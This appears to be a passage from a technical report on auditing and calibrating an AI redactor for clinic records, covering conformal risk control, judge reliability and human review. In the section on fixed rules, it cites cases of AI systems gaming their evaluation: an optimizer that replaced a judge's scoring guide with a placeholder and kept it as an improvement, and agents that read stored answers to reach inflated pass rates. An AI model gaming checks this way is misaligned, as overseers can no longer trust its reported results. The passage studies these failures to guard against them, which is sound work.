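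Relying on a model to do the search is risky because models are much better at checking a list than at noticing what it lacks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which models caught items wrongly added to an answer key six to seven times as often as items wrongly left out. It attributes this gap to a reviewer being able to question only the candidates it can name.

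De Bourcy and colleagues found a similar difference when they used GPT-5.4 to look for labeling errors in their benchmark. Human reviewers agreed with all 100 of the GPT-5.4 decisions they checked on items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark hadn't labeled. They agreed with only 85% of the decisions they checked on items that the benchmark had labeled but Privacy Filter had missed, so the researchers corrected only the first kind of error.

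Waiting for complaints is also no substitute for searching for misses. Prosecutors' offices using Walia and colleagues' police-report redactor reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of the reports it processed, while the researchers estimated a rate of 3.3% for longer narratives. The documents differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but people who aren't looking for leaks probably report only some of them.

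### Setting the threshold with labeled documents

An audit measures the miss rate at the current threshold. With *conformal risk control*, the clinic can instead use labeled documents to choose a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for any model with an adjustable level of caution.

Let $\lambda$ be that level, with higher values masking more. For each of $n$ labeled documents, the clinic computes a loss, such as the share of sensitive items that the redactor misses at that setting. Let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss, $B$ the largest possible loss for one document and $\alpha$ the target. The clinic uses the least aggressive setting for which

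$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The second term represents the redactor's worst possible result on the next document. If the average stays within the target even with this term included, the expected loss on a new document is also within the target. This holds whether or not the model's probabilities are calibrated, so the method is useful when a self-trained model gives unreliable probabilities near 1%.

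With 1,000 labeled documents, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 1%, the observed loss may be at most 0.90%:

| Labeled documents | Highest observed loss allowed at a 1% target | At a 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | no threshold qualifies | no threshold qualifies |
| 99 | 0 | no threshold qualifies |
| 1,000 | 0.90% | almost 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.98% | 0.08% |

With fewer than 99 documents, $B/(n+1)$ alone exceeds 1%, so the method defaults to the most aggressive setting, which in redaction means masking everything.

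A 1% target can still allow many misses. If each of the 1,000 documents has 20 sensitive items, a loss of 0.90% means 180 misses. A clinic that wants to limit the number of exposed documents can instead set the loss to 1 for any document with a miss, and then at most nine of the 1,000 documents may have one. It should also leave out documents with no sensitive items, because their loss is always zero and would lower the average.

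The clinic sets a target instead of a cost ratio, but it can still check what ratio the target implies. If the method selects a threshold of 0.3%, and the probabilities are accurate there, the clinic is acting as if one miss were as bad as 332 false alarms.

### What the guarantee requires

The labeled documents and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from the same files. The loss must also never rise when the redactor becomes more aggressive. A threshold on each span's probability meets this condition because lowering it only adds masks. Telling a language model to "be more careful" may not meet it, since the model could mask a new item and stop masking an old one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic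 Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that don't meet it, if the choice of setting doesn't depend too much on any single document.

Further training voids the guarantee, even if it improves the redactor. A threshold of 0.3% was set using the old model's probabilities, and the new model may give the same patient number a probability of 0.1%. A clinic that uses self-rewarding training therefore has to stop training before it sets the threshold, and set it again with labeled documents after any later update. It can't set the threshold with documents the model trained on, because the redactor will probably do better on those than on new ones.

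New kinds of document cause the same problem, because a threshold chosen on phone logs gives no guarantee for discharge letters. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the labeled documents if the clinic knows how much more common each type has become, but reweighting can't help with a type that was absent from the sample.

The guarantee also holds only on average. In a test of it on medical images, with 1,000 labeled images and a target of 10%, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual thresholds slightly exceeded the target. Differences between documents matter more. *ReCIRC* (2026) points out that one threshold can protect easy inputs more than necessary while leaving the miss rate on hard ones far above the target. For example, if bed numbers make up 0.5% of sensitive items, the redactor could expose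 every one and still meet a 1% target.

*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) found this problem in software that confirms whether surgeons have reached a safe view before they cut. With a 10% target, the overall rate of false confirmations was almost exactly 10%, but it was 17–21% on videos that experts disagreed about. Counting those errors 5 or 11 times as heavily still left the rate on disputed videos at 16–19%. Setting a separate limit for these videos worked, but one version of the software then gave timely confirmation in only 11% of the cases where it should have, down from 33%. In redaction, the clinic could set a separate limit for each kind of item and use the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. At a 1% target, each kind needs at least 99 documents that contain it.

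### Where to spend scarce labels

A clinic with 1,500 labeled logs could use them to audit the redactor, set its threshold or train it. Only auditing shows whether the other two worked, although it doesn't improve the redactor by itself. Labels used for auditing can't also be used to train the model or choose between its versions. Zhou's hidden comparison with the known solutions met this condition and showed that the judge's rising pass rate was not evidence of improvement.

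Setting a threshold can help a lot when the redactor already ranks items well. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) tuned Privacy Filter's threshold on labeled examples, which raised its F1 from 0.33 to 0.51 on a test with 82 kinds of personal information. A different model that they trained on the task reached 0.79. F1 doesn't weight misses more heavily than false alarms, but the comparison suggests that a new threshold can't make up for what the model hasn't learned. If the redactor gives bed numbers a probability of 0.001%, only a threshold low enough to black out nearly everything would catch them.

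Training can teach the redactor to recognize those items, often with few labels. On SPY, fine-tuning Privacy Filter on 1% of the training data raised recall from 79.5% to 87.1%, and 10% raised it to 96.0%. Precision rose from 41.4% to 96.3%, partly because the model learned whose details are labeled private in SPY. Uppala reports that another model overtook Privacy Filter after about 500 labeled examples on English synthetic data and about 1,000 on medical text. The other model may need more examples than this, because Uppala gave it credit for any overlap with an item but required exact boundaries from Privacy Filter.

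Labels can improve a system without entering the reward. Walia and colleagues read the errors found in validation and revised the redactor to address them, which cut its failure rate by nearly 80%. When a system consistently misses something, such as bed numbers, adding a rule may be faster and more reliable than relying on a few penalties in the reward.

The clinic can also combine these uses. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) trained a tumor-detection model to account for the later threshold choice, which cut false positives by 23–42% at the same guaranteed miss rate. The clinic might train on 500 logs, set the threshold with another 500 and audit the result on the last 500. For a 1% target, the threshold would have to keep the observed loss on the second group at or below 0.80%. If none of the last 500 logs contained a miss, the clinic could be 95% confident that at most 0.6% of similar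 logs would contain one. With only 100 labeled logs, the clinic would do better to use them all for an audit and have people review every redaction.

Wrong labels do more damage in training than in an audit, where someone can check a surprising result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote its own prompts for reviewing contracts. After a data-loading error reversed a label, the system deleted correct compliance rules to match the wrong label.

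### Fixed rules that a judge can't overrule

Wahi mainly recommends letting mechanical checks reject an output the judge approves, but never approve one the judge rejects. In an early version of the system, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human average than the real scores, so the system adopted the broken prompt as an improvement. Checking that the replies contained scores would have caught the error.

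In redaction, a program could reject any output that still contains a number in the clinic's patient-number format. During training, such outputs would get the lowest reward regardless of the judge's verdict. If every version leaves 70931 in the log, they all get the same penalty, which gives GRPO no training signal, but the program can still keep the log from leaving the clinic.

Using fixed patterns and a search for the résumé owner's name, Yashwant and colleagues caught 800 of the 900 personal details. The other 100 were the names of references, which followed no pattern and had not been given to the program. A clinic could search for the names of all its patients, although this would also mask some ordinary words that are surnames.

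Patterns can also cause many false alarms. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* found that over 99% of the supposed driver's license numbers in its transcripts, and 93% of the supposed phone numbers, were something else. Typing errors can cause patterns to miss identifiers. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, a redactor left in a date because someone had typed it as "3//2019". So passing every rule isn't evidence that a document is safe.

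Wahi also suggests test cases that no honest system can pass. The clinic could store a deliberately wrong answer for one invented log. If the redactor matched it, the model almost certainly had access to the answers. In one of Wahi's tests, agents that read stored answers had a pass rate of 100% but a true success rate of 68%.

### Sending uncertain items to people

Reviewers don't have to read everything if the redactor sends them only doubtful spans. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 100, and reviewing one span has a loss of 0.2. Suppose also that the reviewer recognizes a share $h$ of sensitive spans and never masks a harmless one. For a span with probability $p$ of being sensitive, the expected loss is $100p$ for leaving it in, $1-p$ for masking it and $0.2 + 100p(1-h)$ for sending it to review.

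| Share of sensitive spans the reviewer recognizes | Review is cheapest when the probability is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% and 80% |
| 90% | 0.22% and 7.3% |
| 50% | 0.4% and 1.6% |

When reviewers make mistakes, it is often better to mask a doubtful span than to send it to review. If a clinic sent every span scored between 10% and 90% to review because the model seems least sure about those, reviewers would approve some leaks that the redactor should have masked.

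Reviewers seem to do best when someone has already pointed out the item. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, clinicians labeled the same records separately, and one found 98.6% of what the other had marked. Every difference arose because one of them had overlooked a word, and they always agreed once both had seen it. The study covered fairly standard identifiers, but people agree much less about items whose sensitivity depends on context, so the last row of the table may be more realistic for those.

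Even with a review queue, people still need to search a random sample of complete logs, and even trained people miss things in such searches. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports that models found personal details in 65 of 2,066 emergency notes that human annotators had marked as containing none. Ji and colleagues cite a harder test, in which a program replaced the identifiers it found with realistic fakes. Experts who read the result spotted only 26.8% of the real identifiers the program had missed, and 62.8% of the items they suspected were real were fakes. Because fakes make missed identifiers harder to spot, they protect patients from hostile readers, but an auditor should see the original text.

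The clinic can estimate how much its reviewers overlook by having two of them search the same logs separately. If one finds 40 misses, the other finds 36, and 30 are on both lists, the standard estimate is $40 \times 36 / 30 = 48$ misses in total. Together they found 46, so about two remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers overlook different things, and it is too low if some items are hard for everyone to find. Like a comparison of two models' lists, it also leaves out kinds of item that neither reviewer recognizes as sensitive, so at least one reviewer should work on the ward.
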